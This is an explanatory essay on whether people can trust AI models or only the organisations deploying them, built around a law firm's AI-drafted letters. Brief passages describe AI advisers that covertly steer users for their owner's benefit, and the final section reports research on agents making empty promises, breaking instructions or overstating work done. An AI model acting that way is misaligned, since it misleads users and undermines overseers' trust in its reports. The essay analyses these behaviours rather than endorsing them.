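# Trusting an AI Model and Trusting the Organisation Around It

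## What it means to trust a model or the system around it

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI), a topic in philosophy, engineering and public policy, concerns when people may reasonably act on what an AI system produces, and on whom or what they depend when they do. A customer who receives an AI-generated answer usually depends on both a model and an organisational system. The model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph of advice. The organisational system is the people, procedures, checks and sanctions through which an organisation uses the model and takes responsibility for its output. A reason to trust one may not be a reason to trust the other. Because a model's answers are only probably right, a practical question is whether an organisation's checks can justify relying on them anyway.

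Suppose a firm that advises small businesses on employment law sends its clients 1,000 written answers a month. A language model drafts each answer and an employee checks it before release. A café owner asks how much notice she must give a waiter, receives the answer "thirty days" on the firm's letterhead, and acts on it. She may be trusting the model, since it produced the answer. But she may not know that the firm uses one, in which case she is more plausibly trusting the employee who approved the draft, or the firm itself, which she could sue. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. She may also be trusting the developer, the company that built the model. Any of these four could fail even if the other three work as they should. The model can produce a wrong figure, the developer can have sold it for work it does badly, the employee can approve the draft without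 checking it carefully, and the firm can have allowed only ninety seconds for each check.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. After the words "The notice period is", the token "thirty" might have a probability of 70 per cent, "sixty" 20 per cent, and all other tokens together 10 per cent. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A page of advice takes several hundred draws. If the café owner asked the same question ten times, about seven of the answers would give thirty days. The output is called probabilistic because it is drawn from a probability distribution,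 so it may vary between runs and is right only some of the time.

A setting called temperature controls the randomness of a model's output. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When two tokens have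 almost the same probability, that small difference can change which one the software picks. Once the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Queens is part of New York City, so both versions were true. Variation and error are separate, and a firm that eliminates variation may still have many errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. They also asked for Kalai's birthday, telling the model to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

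Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A stranger's name doesn't help anyone work out their birthday, so a model has nothing to generalise from if the date appeared in its training text only once or never. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune their models to these tests end up with models that guess.

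On the page, a guess looks just like a well-founded answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 737 free-text legal questions to 15 models and scored the 11,055 answers twice, once for how well the answer addressed the question and once for how far it agreed with an expert's reference answer. The correlation between the two scores was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Staying on topic, which is not quite the same as being fluent, is one of the few signs of quality a lay client can see, but here it was almost no guide to whether an answer agreed with the expert's. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found, in experiments with older models, that people overestimated how often the answers were right, and that longer explanations raised their confidence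 even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

The probabilities inside the model carry some information about the chance of error, but users do not normally see them. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the model's explanations so that low probabilities came with hedged wording, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The firm could therefore, in principle, print a mark of confidence on every letter, but asking the model how sure it is would be a poor way to get one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign more confidence to an answer when it is presented as their own than when a user supplies it, and that their confidence in answers presented as their own matches actual accuracy less well.

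### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on the assumption that something will work, with no moral expectation of it. People rely on shelves, calculators and the weather. Trust is reliance plus a further element, which Durán and Pozzi (2025) call the "extra factor" in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. Philosophers disagree about what it is.

The usual way to tell trust from reliance, which goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, is by what people may properly feel when things go wrong. Those who trust, Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the example of a teacher who notices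 that someone passes the office door every day at five minutes to noon, and who starts to treat this as the signal to leave for class. The teacher has no complaint if the passer-by stays at home one day, but could feel betrayed if the passer-by had promised to knock and did not.

Baier distinguishes trust from other forms of reliance by its dependence on another's good will. She describes shoppers who keep buying from a local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They may count on the shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep the food safe, and to that extent they rely on the shopkeeper without trusting. A client who acts on the firm's letters only because the firm fears lawsuits also relies without trusting, though her reliance may be sensible. This is awkward for organisations because sanctions help make their systems work, yet by Baier's standard sanctions give grounds for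 reliance but not for trust.

In the case of the wrong notice period, the test gives different results for different parties. If the firm promised that a person would read every answer and nobody read this one, the café owner can feel betrayed. If the employee read it carefully and still missed the error, "let down" is closer. On Baier's account, the owner can only be disappointed in the model. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a paper on Baier's legacy, argues that most later philosophers ignore the difference between betraying people and merely letting them down. Other accounts replace good will with something else. The philosopher Katherine Hawley requires a commitment by the trusted party, a view set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Nguyen describes a form of trust that consists in no longer questioning whether a thing will work, which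 allows for trust in objects.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make that attitude well placed, whether or not anyone holds it. Durán and Pozzi give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know this. Prejudice can also lead people to doubt an honest and competent speaker. Likewise, the café owner's confidence in the firm is not evidence that the firm deserves it.

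### Calibrated trust

Engineers have mostly used a narrower notion of trust that leaves out betrayal. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See of research on automated machinery, treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. It treats reliance as the behaviour that may follow. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

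On this approach, safety depends on whether trust is calibrated, meaning that confidence matches how reliable the system is for the task. Overtrust is more confidence than the system's abilities justify, and distrust is less. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) calls the latter undertrust. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

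Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular tasks, so Lee and See also call for specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular parts or functions. Suppose the firm's letters are right 98 per cent of the time on notice periods and 80 per cent of the time on the status of foreign workers. A client who is 90 per cent confident in all of them may be about right overall, but she trusts the letters on notice periods too little and those on foreign workers far too much. Specificity also applies to people and their organisations. Lee and See cite research showing that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, whereas their trust in the organisation depends on whether they find it supportive and just. They also note that people trust engineers they know nothing about because of the education and regulation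 behind the role. A client who has never met the reviewing employee can base her trust in the review only on the employee's role and organisation.

### Output, process and system

Ben Goldhaber's *The Levels of Trust* offers a more practical way to divide up the question, with three levels at which to judge whether an AI adviser is trustworthy. The object level covers the output itself, including whether answers are factual, whether they have been consistently factual, and whether they leave out anything important. The process level covers whether a user or third party can trace the sources, and whether the process either treats competing views fairly and takes no side or is open about the side it takes, as a lawyer is. The system level covers the wider world and the incentives of everyone who could influence the answers.

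For the café owner, the output is the letter about notice. The process includes the model's draft and the employee's check. At the system level, she would want to know who pays the firm, what it loses if it makes an error, and whether the developer could alter the model without telling anyone. Goldhaber's levels therefore don't match the division between model and organisation, since the process involves both. The levels are useful mainly for showing how little can be concluded from a good record. Goldhaber imagines an adviser that gives excellent travel advice until the day it urges everyone to rebook for Des Moines, home of the company that runs it, and another that is truthful 99 per cent of the time and biased in the remaining 1 per cent. Even if the biased answers fell at random, a client who read 50 letters would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Goldhaber is worried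 about a worse case, in which the bias appears at the moments that matter most.

Confidence in a developer does not automatically extend to its model. Nguyen points out that a climber who wonders about an old rope is asking whether it will hold after the use it has had, not whether the manufacturer meant well. Likewise, a deployer can use a conscientious developer's model for a task the model does badly.

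An organisation can be trustworthy when its model is not, and the reverse. In the Colombian tests, where the models had no internet access, 23.1 per cent of Nemotron 49B's citations were to a correct legal provision, compared with 90.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A firm using the weaker model could still send its clients sound letters if an employee opened every statute a draft cited, removed whatever did not support the advice, and rewrote the rest. Those clients would have no reason to trust the model. If a second firm used the stronger model but its employee only glanced at the tone before sending each letter, roughly one in ten of the citations that reached clients would be wrong, at the rate in those tests, and nobody at the firm would know which. A client who went by the models' test scores alone would choose the second firm. Manrique and colleagues note that lawyers and judges in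 several countries have pasted AI-generated text into briefs and decisions without verifying it, including citations of statutes and cases that do not exist.

There are four main positions on where trust belongs in such a case. One is that only people and institutions are proper objects of trust, so the café owner can trust the firm but only rely on the model. Defenders of trust in technology reply that she can trust the model itself, because trust does not require good will or a promise. A third position, computational reliabilism, is that a belief in a computer's output is justified if the output comes from a process that reliably produces true outputs. On this view, the whole process from question to letter matters. The most sceptical position is that none of these is enough on its own, because every check depends on a checker whom somebody must also trust.

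## The view that only people and institutions can be trusted

People who hold this view can accept that a model is excellent at employment law. But calling a colleague untrustworthy accuses them of something like ill will or carelessness, and on this view it makes no sense to accuse a model of such things, whatever its error rate. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reject the view in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. They explain that, for people who hold it, calling an AI system trustworthy or untrustworthy would be like assigning colours to numbers.

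### Ryan's argument

The philosopher Mark Ryan defends the view in detail. He wrote *In AI We Trust* (2020) in response to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, the organisations that design and use it, and the wider social and technical arrangements around it. Ryan objects only to trusting the technology.

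He sorts philosophers' theories of trust into three accounts. On all three, a person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they fail. The accounts differ on motive. On the rational account, motive is irrelevant, and trusting means calculating that the other party will probably do as hoped. The affective account, which covers Baier's theory, requires the trusted party to act out of good will and to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On the normative account, the trusted party must act from a commitment to do what they ought to, and must be someone others can fairly blame for failing.

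Ryan grants that AI can meet the conditions common to all three accounts of trust. Many people lack confidence in AI, but people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. Its competence depends on engineering, and anyone in a self-driving car is vulnerable.

Ryan argues that AI fails the affective account because it has no feelings. Engineers can program a system to detect what a situation calls for and imitate an emotional response, but nothing matters to the system, including the fact that someone is counting on it. AI also fails the normative account because it cannot bear responsibility. A trusted person has to understand what others expect and be free to decide whether to do it. Ryan imagines a friend who confides that he has kidnapped a politician and is holding him in the basement. The listener should go to the police, even though the kidnapper may feel betrayed. On this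 account, trusting someone means depending on a party who can make such a judgement and be blamed for making it badly.

Ryan also discusses Johnny-Bot, a robot chauffeur imagined by the philosopher Herman Tavani. The robot refuses to drive through a red light even though the passenger's wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. Tavani says the passenger might feel let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no choice. Ryan thinks the passenger's feeling shows only that the trust was misplaced.

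AI does meet the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance, not trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour and plan around it, so on the rational account they trust him, which Ryan thinks is plainly wrong. He also draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about how reliable someone is, yet may reasonably differ over whether to trust that person. For example, negotiators sometimes trust a party with a bad record because there would otherwise be no peace treaty. Ryan concludes that people should say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

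Ryan's argument depends heavily on its definitions. An opponent can accept everything he writes about feelings and responsibility and still deny, as Nguyen does, that trust requires a motive. The usage Ryan rejects is also common among engineers. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), for example, defines trust as a human decision or disposition to rely on an AI system in a given context. That definition seems unlikely to give an engineer a false belief about AI. If Ryan's conclusion matters outside philosophy, it is probably because of his claim about how calling AI "trustworthy" affects responsibility.

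### Who is responsible when a model is wrong

Ryan's practical objection is that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. He is partly answering Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who claimed in 2004 that nobody has enough control over learning machines to be fairly held responsible for what the machines do. Ryan replies that any company selling a product has a duty to make sure it does no harm, even if the product can act on its own. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer cannot excuse itself by saying the car made the decision. Ryan suspects that manufacturers would use this excuse if they could, because it would let them release cars sooner. He accepts that holding them responsible may slow them down.

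The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has a similar answer to those who say that AI is too complex for anyone to trace responsibility. She points out that institutions are also complex and act autonomously, yet they remain accountable, in many cases because they keep records of who did what and why (reported in Freiman, 2022, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*).

Suppose the firm writes to the café owner that it has replaced its AI adviser after the adviser made a mistake. The model loses nothing by being replaced, even though the letter makes it sound like a careless employee who has been dismissed. The managers who chose the model and allowed ninety seconds for each check keep their jobs.

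Ryan does not cite a case in which the word "trustworthy" helped a company escape blame, and people can call a bridge trustworthy and still sue the builder if it collapses. Restricting the word may also make criticism harder. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that if only agents can be trusted, people lose some of their ability to distrust things that are not agents. Critics can reasonably call a model "unreliable" when it makes many errors, but they may want to say more than that. Zanotti and colleagues mention programs for detecting skin cancer, some of which do significantly worse on dark skin, and argue that people want AI to be fair, reasonably transparent and respectful of human autonomy as well as accurate. Ryan could reply that all of these are duties of the companies involved. That seems right, but a hospital choosing between two programs still needs a way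 to say which one has these qualities.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the expert group's 52 members, attacked the European phrase "trustworthy AI". In an April 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called it "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that good, robust AI will let an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. This point is stronger than the one about words because it means that improving a model can make its owner's character matter more. For example, if the café owner's legal adviser secretly worked for employers' suppliers, a more persuasive model would make the adviser more dangerous to her.

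Metzinger also called the trustworthy AI story "a marketing narrative invented by industry". Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports his warning that technology firms were funding academic ethics work to create an illusion of action and so delay real regulation. Freiman rightly separates this complaint from the conceptual one, since a phrase can be useful to marketers and still make sense. Metzinger considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, though he was not proud of them.

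Freiman predicted that people would keep using the phrase whatever philosophers thought of it, and they have. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that AI agents should be "epistemically trustworthy", which requires virtuous behaviour as well as competence. It also calls for technical and social safeguards around the agents, so the proposal does not rely on the model alone.

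### Friends and services

The security expert Bruce Schneier reaches a similar conclusion about responsibility without Ryan's theory of motives. In *AI and Trust*, a talk at the Harvard Kennedy School, Schneier (2023) distinguished interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust, the kind people have in a friend whose intentions they know, rests on morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably and predictably, and it rests mainly on laws and on security technologies that constrain behaviour. A friend or the post office will probably get a package across town, but only social trust can support a worldwide delivery company.

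Social trust is often trust in an organisation more than in the individuals who do its work. Schneier trusted the airline to put trained and rested pilots in its cockpits more than he trusted the pilot who flew him to the talk. He thinks food is probably safer at a fast-food restaurant with teenage staff than at an expensive restaurant, because company systems guide everything the fast-food staff do. Similarly, the law firm's letters might be good even if a mediocre lawyer checks them, provided the procedure makes up for the lawyer's weaknesses.

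Schneier argues that because one word covers both kinds of trust, people treat companies as friends when they are services, and companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts. He predicted that AI would make the confusion worse and that the companies controlling it would profit. People naturally ascribe human qualities to anything that converses with them, and they will tell a personal assistant a great deal about themselves. They also tend to assume that things are the same inside as on the surface. This works for humans, but a chatbot's friendly conversation hides a commercial system. It may recommend a hotel because the hotel suits the user or because the hotel paid the company. Schneier calls such a service a double agent because it appears to work for the user while also working for its owner. He adds that the human-like manner is a design choice and that companies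 could make their chatbots look more like search engines.

His evidence is mostly an analogy with the internet, where companies already sell places in search results and social media feeds. Zanotti and colleagues give a more direct example, Replika, a chatbot that its makers market as a virtual friend. So at least one company openly encourages people to confuse a chatbot with a friend, though this does not show how often ordinary assistants steer their users for money.

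Schneier does not expect the market to solve the problem. He wants governments to make companies disclose when they use AI, how they trained it and what biases it has, to set safety rules, and to impose penalties large enough to change behaviour. In 2023 he also proposed that companies handling personal data should have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, as doctors and lawyers do. The version he gave at a security conference two years later, also called *AI and Trust*, leaves out that proposal and concentrates more on tampering. Schneier (2025) warns that an accurate model may still give a biased answer because a foreign government or a criminal has manipulated its training data or its input. In this version, a company must be both honest and able to protect its model from others to be trusted.

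Both versions criticise lawmakers for regulating AI systems instead of the humans behind them. This seems unfair to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places its duties on the companies that supply and use the systems. Both versions also depend on governments to regulate well, but people who are sceptical of all guardians doubt that governments will.

Although Ryan and Schneier would hold the same people responsible, they disagree about what trust is. Ryan's sexist employer, who behaves well because he fears the courts, is an example of Schneier's social trust working as intended. Schneier therefore says that laws could turn AI into trustworthy services, whereas Ryan would call those services only reliable. Ryan's stricter standard is as hard for organisations to meet as Baier's, since many of them also behave well out of fear of sanctions.

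### Can an organisation be trusted?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that it makes sense to speak of trusting institutions or AI only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. Katherine Hawley's commitment theory seems to leave the most room for trust in organisations. Hawley's example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells it, is a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who counts on eating the leftovers is only relying on the colleague's poor judgement of quantities. But if the two have agreed to eat together and the colleague brings nothing, it is reasonable to feel betrayed. Firms regularly make commitments in contracts and advertisements, so one might expect Hawley to accept that people can trust them.

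In her 2017 chapter *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley doubts that people need to think of organisations as trustworthy or untrustworthy, rather than merely reliable or unreliable. People do need the notion of trustworthiness for individuals, because nobody has a general duty to be reliable and the notion picks out the matters in which a person does have one. But the public can simply require its institutions to be reliable in the ways that matter to it. Hawley compares an organisation's statement to a reading from a complicated machine. The designers, operators and maintainers are responsible for making the machine accurate, but none of them personally vouches for the reading. If it is wrong, people can resent whoever was at fault without knowing their names, much as they resent the unknown person who wrote graffiti on their front door.

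Hawley's answer was tentative, but if she is right, institutions cannot be trusted either, only people. The café owner would be relying on the firm without trusting it, just as she relies on the model. She could trust only individuals, most of whom she will never meet.

Bennett (2023) replies to Hawley in *Trusting groups* and concedes that resentment towards a company may be out of place. Many people were angry with BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but a company arguably cannot feel the pain it has caused. Bennett argues that trust requires only a party that can make commitments, act on them and respond to other people's reasons, and that organisations can do all three. A company that runs a factory takes on legal obligations about pollution, can work out what they require, and can change its methods to meet them. A trade union may revise its strategy after members object. Bennett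 also notes that a resident worried about the factory can test the waste water or take the company's word for it, and that the company's honesty matters only in the second case.

He also argues that trust in an organisation is not always trust in its members. A client may think well of everyone who works in a large bureaucracy and still expect it to break its promises because it is badly organised. Similarly, the firm's reviewing employee may be honest and skilled, but with ninety seconds for each letter she might still miss a wrong notice period. A client who knew only her character would be too confident.

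Hawley could say that the bureaucracy is merely unreliable, so this example does not prove that people need a separate idea of trust. Bennett's better argument is that motives have value of their own. He would prefer a political party to carry out a policy out of conviction rather than fear of the voters. Motives also matter in practice. A firm that checks its letters only because a regulator inspects them may stop when the inspections stop, while a firm committed to accuracy has a reason to continue. But a client usually cannot tell which kind of firm she is dealing with.

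### Artificial agents

Karen Jones, whose work is a main source for the affective account of trust, set a condition for trust that some AI systems may meet. In a 1996 article quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote that people can trust only things that have wills, but she understood wills broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. She excluded machinery because "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". By "artificial" she may have meant only firms and governments, which lawyers sometimes call artificial persons. But her test is whether a thing has a will, and it does not require a human body.

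Ryan limited his paper to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Current AI agents can plan and carry out long and varied pieces of work, so they do not fit neatly into his category. His argument may still apply to them, but it must not also rule out trust in firms. If an AI agent is not a proper object of trust because it feels nothing, then neither is a firm, unless its members' feelings count as its own. Bennett requires only certain capacities, which allows firms to qualify, but an AI agent seems to have some of these capacities too. It can follow an instruction through many steps and revise a draft when a user points out that the law has changed.

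The ability to make a commitment is the harder condition for an AI agent to meet. A model can write "I will check every citation", but it does not face the consequences that people and firms do for breaking a promise. A person may feel guilty and lose a friend, and a firm may lose a lawsuit and have to pay. The most defensible reason for treating firms and models differently is therefore that firms can be held accountable for what they do. This reason belongs to Ryan's normative account. His claims about feelings do not distinguish firms from models.

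This difference depends partly on law, which can change. A legislature could require AI agents to hold insurance or money of their own to compensate victims. That would make an agent more like a firm, but it could also let people escape responsibility, as Ryan fears. A developer might give its agent a small fund, leave the agent liable for a large loss, and keep the rest of its own money.

### What changes if people can only rely on a model

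If the café owner calls her attitude to the letter reliance instead of trust, much of the practical question stays the same. Whether she should act on the letter still depends on how often such letters are wrong, how serious a mistake would be and how easily she could get a second opinion.

The distinction does affect how far she should go beyond the evidence. It is sometimes sensible to trust a person more than the evidence supports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who trust a teenager with an important task in the hope that the trust will make the teenager more responsible. A model does not become more accurate because a client trusts it, so she should rely on it only as far as its record on similar questions supports.

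Who pays for mistakes also matters. Suppose 2 per cent of the firm's letters are wrong and each wrong letter costs the client £5,000, so the average loss is £100 a letter. If the firm fully compensates clients for four out of five of these errors, their average loss falls to £20, although the letters are wrong just as often. A client who would otherwise have gone elsewhere may then reasonably rely on the same letters. The firm sends 1,000 letters a month, so it would pay about £80,000 a month in compensation and have a strong reason to improve its checks. However, compensation does not help clients who never discover the mistake, and it may not help the waiter, who has no contract with the firm and could lose his job with too little notice.

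## The view that a model can itself be trusted

Ryan denies that people can trust a model, because a model has no motives and cannot bear responsibility. Nguyen accepts that a climbing rope has no motives but argues that a climber can still trust it, in a sense that goes beyond reliance. He thinks theories like Baier's and Hawley's describe one form of trust but overlook this one, and he does not want to replace them.

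### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen defines this form of trust as "an attitude of not questioning" that a thing will do what the person needs from it. The person is disposed both to accept at once that the thing will work and to set aside doubts about accepting this. Both dispositions come in degrees, and strong evidence can overcome them. Someone who trusts a friend about films may find that the friend got one cast list wrong and still trust the friend about other films.

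People crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes have to rely on the ground, but they test it and worry about it at every step. On a pavement they also rely on the ground, but they trust it and think about something else. Nguyen noticed the same difference in himself after another driver lost control and hit his car head-on. He still relied on other drivers, and his opinion of their good will had not changed, but he could no longer drive without suspecting them.

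The rope shows how reliance can turn into trust. A beginner may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still be unable to stop worrying. The climbing teacher Arno Ilgner has beginners jump off from just above their last anchor point until falling bores them, then climb a little higher and repeat the exercise. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen treats his phone's calendar in the same way. He follows its alerts and assumes he is free if there are none. He uses the calendar much as he uses his memory. People have too little attention to re-examine every memory before acting on it, and trust lets them use outside resources just as directly.

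Nguyen also uses the comparison with memory to explain betrayal by objects. People say that their memory or their shaking hands have betrayed them, although neither can make a promise. A part of them has stopped working as a part should. Phones, ropes and the ground can also become part of how a person thinks and moves, and their failure causes a similar shock. He quotes an earthquake survivor who felt betrayed by the ground and called it "the ultimate treachery". A shelf that collapses is only annoying, because it was never part of how anyone thinks or moves.

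Critics can reply that this is a metaphor. Durán and Pozzi say that it would be inappropriate to demand an apology from a car, whereas a friend who reveals a secret does owe one. Nguyen concedes that objects are not open to moral criticism, so he and his critics may disagree mostly about the meaning of "trust". Viehoff shows that the definition still affects which cases count as trust. On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trusted Kant if they set their clocks by him without thinking about it, while someone who believes in a friend's good will but keeps checking up on them may only be relying on them. Viehoff argues that either concept would serve, as long as everyone shared it and knew what they were doing.

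Whatever it is called, the attitude is common and matters to the law firm. The café owner has hardly made the model part of her thinking, since she reads one letter and may not know that a model wrote it. The employee who reads 1,000 drafts a month is much more likely to have done so.

### Why trust in a model is not just trust in its makers

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg offers a simpler explanation, that people who feel betrayed by a phone are really holding the company behind it to account. Other philosophers say the same about AI. Durán and Pozzi call this the reductive account because it reduces trust in a system to trust in its designers and developers. Nguyen gives two reasons to reject it.

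His first reason is that some artefacts have outgrown their makers' ability to understand or control them. Engineers train machine-learning systems but often cannot explain how they work internally. Networks of users on social media have likewise developed in ways the companies did not intend. An honest and careful developer might therefore be unable to explain why its model wrote "thirty days". This suggests that confidence in the developer and confidence in the model are different things. But Goldberg could answer that a company is accountable for releasing a product it doesn't understand. The makers' ignorance is also a reason for users to be less confident in the product.

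His second reason is that a manufacturer's honesty does not settle what state a particular object is in. The old rope showed this, and the same is true of a model in use, although a model does not wear out. The developer may replace one version with another. The law firm gives the model a prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that accompanies every question. An instruction to keep answers short could lead the model to leave out an exception that applies to the waiter. The firm may also connect the model to tools, such as a database of statutes, and the database may predate a change in the law. The café owner could then receive a wrong answer even though the developer was honest and built a good model.

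The second reason seems stronger than the first, since it applies even to products that their makers understand completely. However, a climber can check her rope by hand before using it, whereas a client cannot inspect a model that runs on a developer's servers, and even the deployer may not notice a change. Nguyen has a similar worry about Google Search, which contains components from thousands of outside researchers and institutions and which Google could alter without its users knowing. If the firm wants to know whether it is using the same model as last month, it may have to rely on what the developer says. Trust in the makers is then part of the evidence about the model, though it is not the same as trust in the model.

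The philosopher Philip Nickel separates trust from blame in his account of medical AI. As Viehoff explains it, people trust a system when they give it discretion over something they value and expect it to serve its purpose, but they blame its designers if it fails. This answers much of Ryan's worry about responsibility, because the café owner could say she trusted the model and still hold a company to account.

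### Three other treatments of trust in objects

Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees with Nguyen that people really trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight, but thinks they are making a mistake. According to Viehoff, the mistake is that they attribute to the object features that only agents have, so a fully informed person would speak of trusting a ladder only as a metaphor. This seems doubtful for ladders, since few people imagine that a ladder means well. It is more plausible for chatbots, which talk in a friendly way and say "I". A user who trusts a chatbot because it seems to care is making the mistake Tallant describes, but a user who has stopped thinking about whether it works is not.

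Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, separate the decision to stop checking from the belief that it is safe to stop. Simple trust, in their terms, is a willingness to rely on someone or something without gathering further information about its abilities. Reflective trust is the belief that it is trustworthy, meaning that its properties give good reason to rely on it unchecked. Either can occur without the other, and the full form, paradigmatic trust, combines them. For example, two colleagues whose countries have been at war may each believe, from experience, that the other is trustworthy and still be unable to stop checking.

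Their main example is a data scientist who helped to build a company's prediction system. She has full trust in its predictions because she understands how it works. But she doesn't know enough about the business to judge whether the system serves the company's goals, so on that matter she has only simple trust. Time pressure can also lead to simple trust. The law firm's employee, with ninety seconds for each letter, may stop checking the model's citations without having concluded that they are accurate. An observer who saw the employee approving drafts quickly could not tell which kind of trust it was.

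Zanotti and colleagues doubt that a lack of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance, but they think arguments about this soon become a clash of intuitions. They ask instead what purpose the idea of trustworthy AI should serve. They answer that trust in AI and trust between people are separate notions with a common core. Both start from reliability, add an ethical element, and give some guarantee to a person at risk. For example, a person on a rickety ladder depends on the attention of the colleague holding it, but also has the assurance that the colleague is morally obliged not to let go on purpose. With AI, the assurance comes from human oversight and from features such as fairness and transparency.

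They do not extend this to lifts and thermostats. AI systems work with more autonomy, often in ways nobody can follow, and on decisions with higher stakes. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. If it overestimates the risk, the defendant may receive too harsh a sentence.

Zanotti and colleagues also consider widening "reliable" to include ethical qualities, which would make the word "trustworthy" unnecessary. They object that this could turn moral questions into design problems and relieve people of responsibility. Their own proposal seems open to the same objection, since fairness and transparency are also largely matters of design. Human oversight, however, is provided by an organisation. If a hospital stopped supervising a cancer-detection program, the program would be less trustworthy on their account, even though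 it had not changed. Some of what they call trustworthy AI is therefore a property of the organisational system.

### Can AI agents meet the older requirements?

Some philosophers defend trust in AI by accepting that trust requires agency and arguing that AI systems have it. Durán and Pozzi summarise these agency-based accounts as holding that AI systems have a minimal form of agency or intention and can bear commitments. Whether that is enough for trust depends on how much the theory of trust requires.

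A system can be an agent in a fairly weak sense. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals such as acquiring knowledge without sustained human input and changes its information environment. The definition leaves open whether the system has justified beliefs, on the grounds that ethics and safety depend on its effects on people. A system that searches case law by itself for an hour and publishes a guide to it would probably qualify. But the definition requires neither good will nor responsibility, so a system could satisfy it and still fail Ryan's tests.

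Under Hawley's theory, trust requires a commitment, and language-model agents make promises easily. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot might tell the café owner that it will write to her when the rules on notice change in April, although nothing in the firm's software will start it again then. Earlier research on agents that agree to instructions and then break them, or that overstate the work they have done, assumed that the agent would still be running when the time came to act. *Empty Commitments* varies what the agent's setup allows it to do and measures whether the model correctly identifies which abilities it has.

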